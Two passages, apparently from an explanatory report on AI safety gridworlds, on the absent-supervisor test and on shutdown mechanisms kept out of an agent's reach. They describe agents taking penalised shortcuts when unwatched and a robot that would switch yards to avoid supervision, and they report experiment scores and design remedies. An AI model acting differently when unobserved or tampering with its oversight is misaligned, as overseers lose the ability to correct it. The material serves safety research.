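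Gallego adds a separate danger flag for language models, which learn by writing rules for themselves between rounds. In the absent-supervisor grid, this flag appears when the visible reward omits the penalty, so it marks exactly the unwatched crossings. Gemini 3 Flash had a median safety score of 41 both with the flag and when reflecting on the reward alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 17 to 25 with the flag, although the paper's text gives 41 for both models. Each method had only three runs, so the evidence that the flag helps is weak. In a separate test with Claude, false flags on 20% of harmless steps lowered the score from 41 to 17. The flag also requires something that can detect a crossing while the supervisor is away, which is effectively constant supervision.

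A designer can also stop the agent from affecting its supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. This restricts the agent's actions without changing its reward. A locked gate between the two yards would keep the delivery robot in the watched one, where the penalty makes going round its best option. If someone left the gate open, changing yards would again be worth 9 instead of 6.
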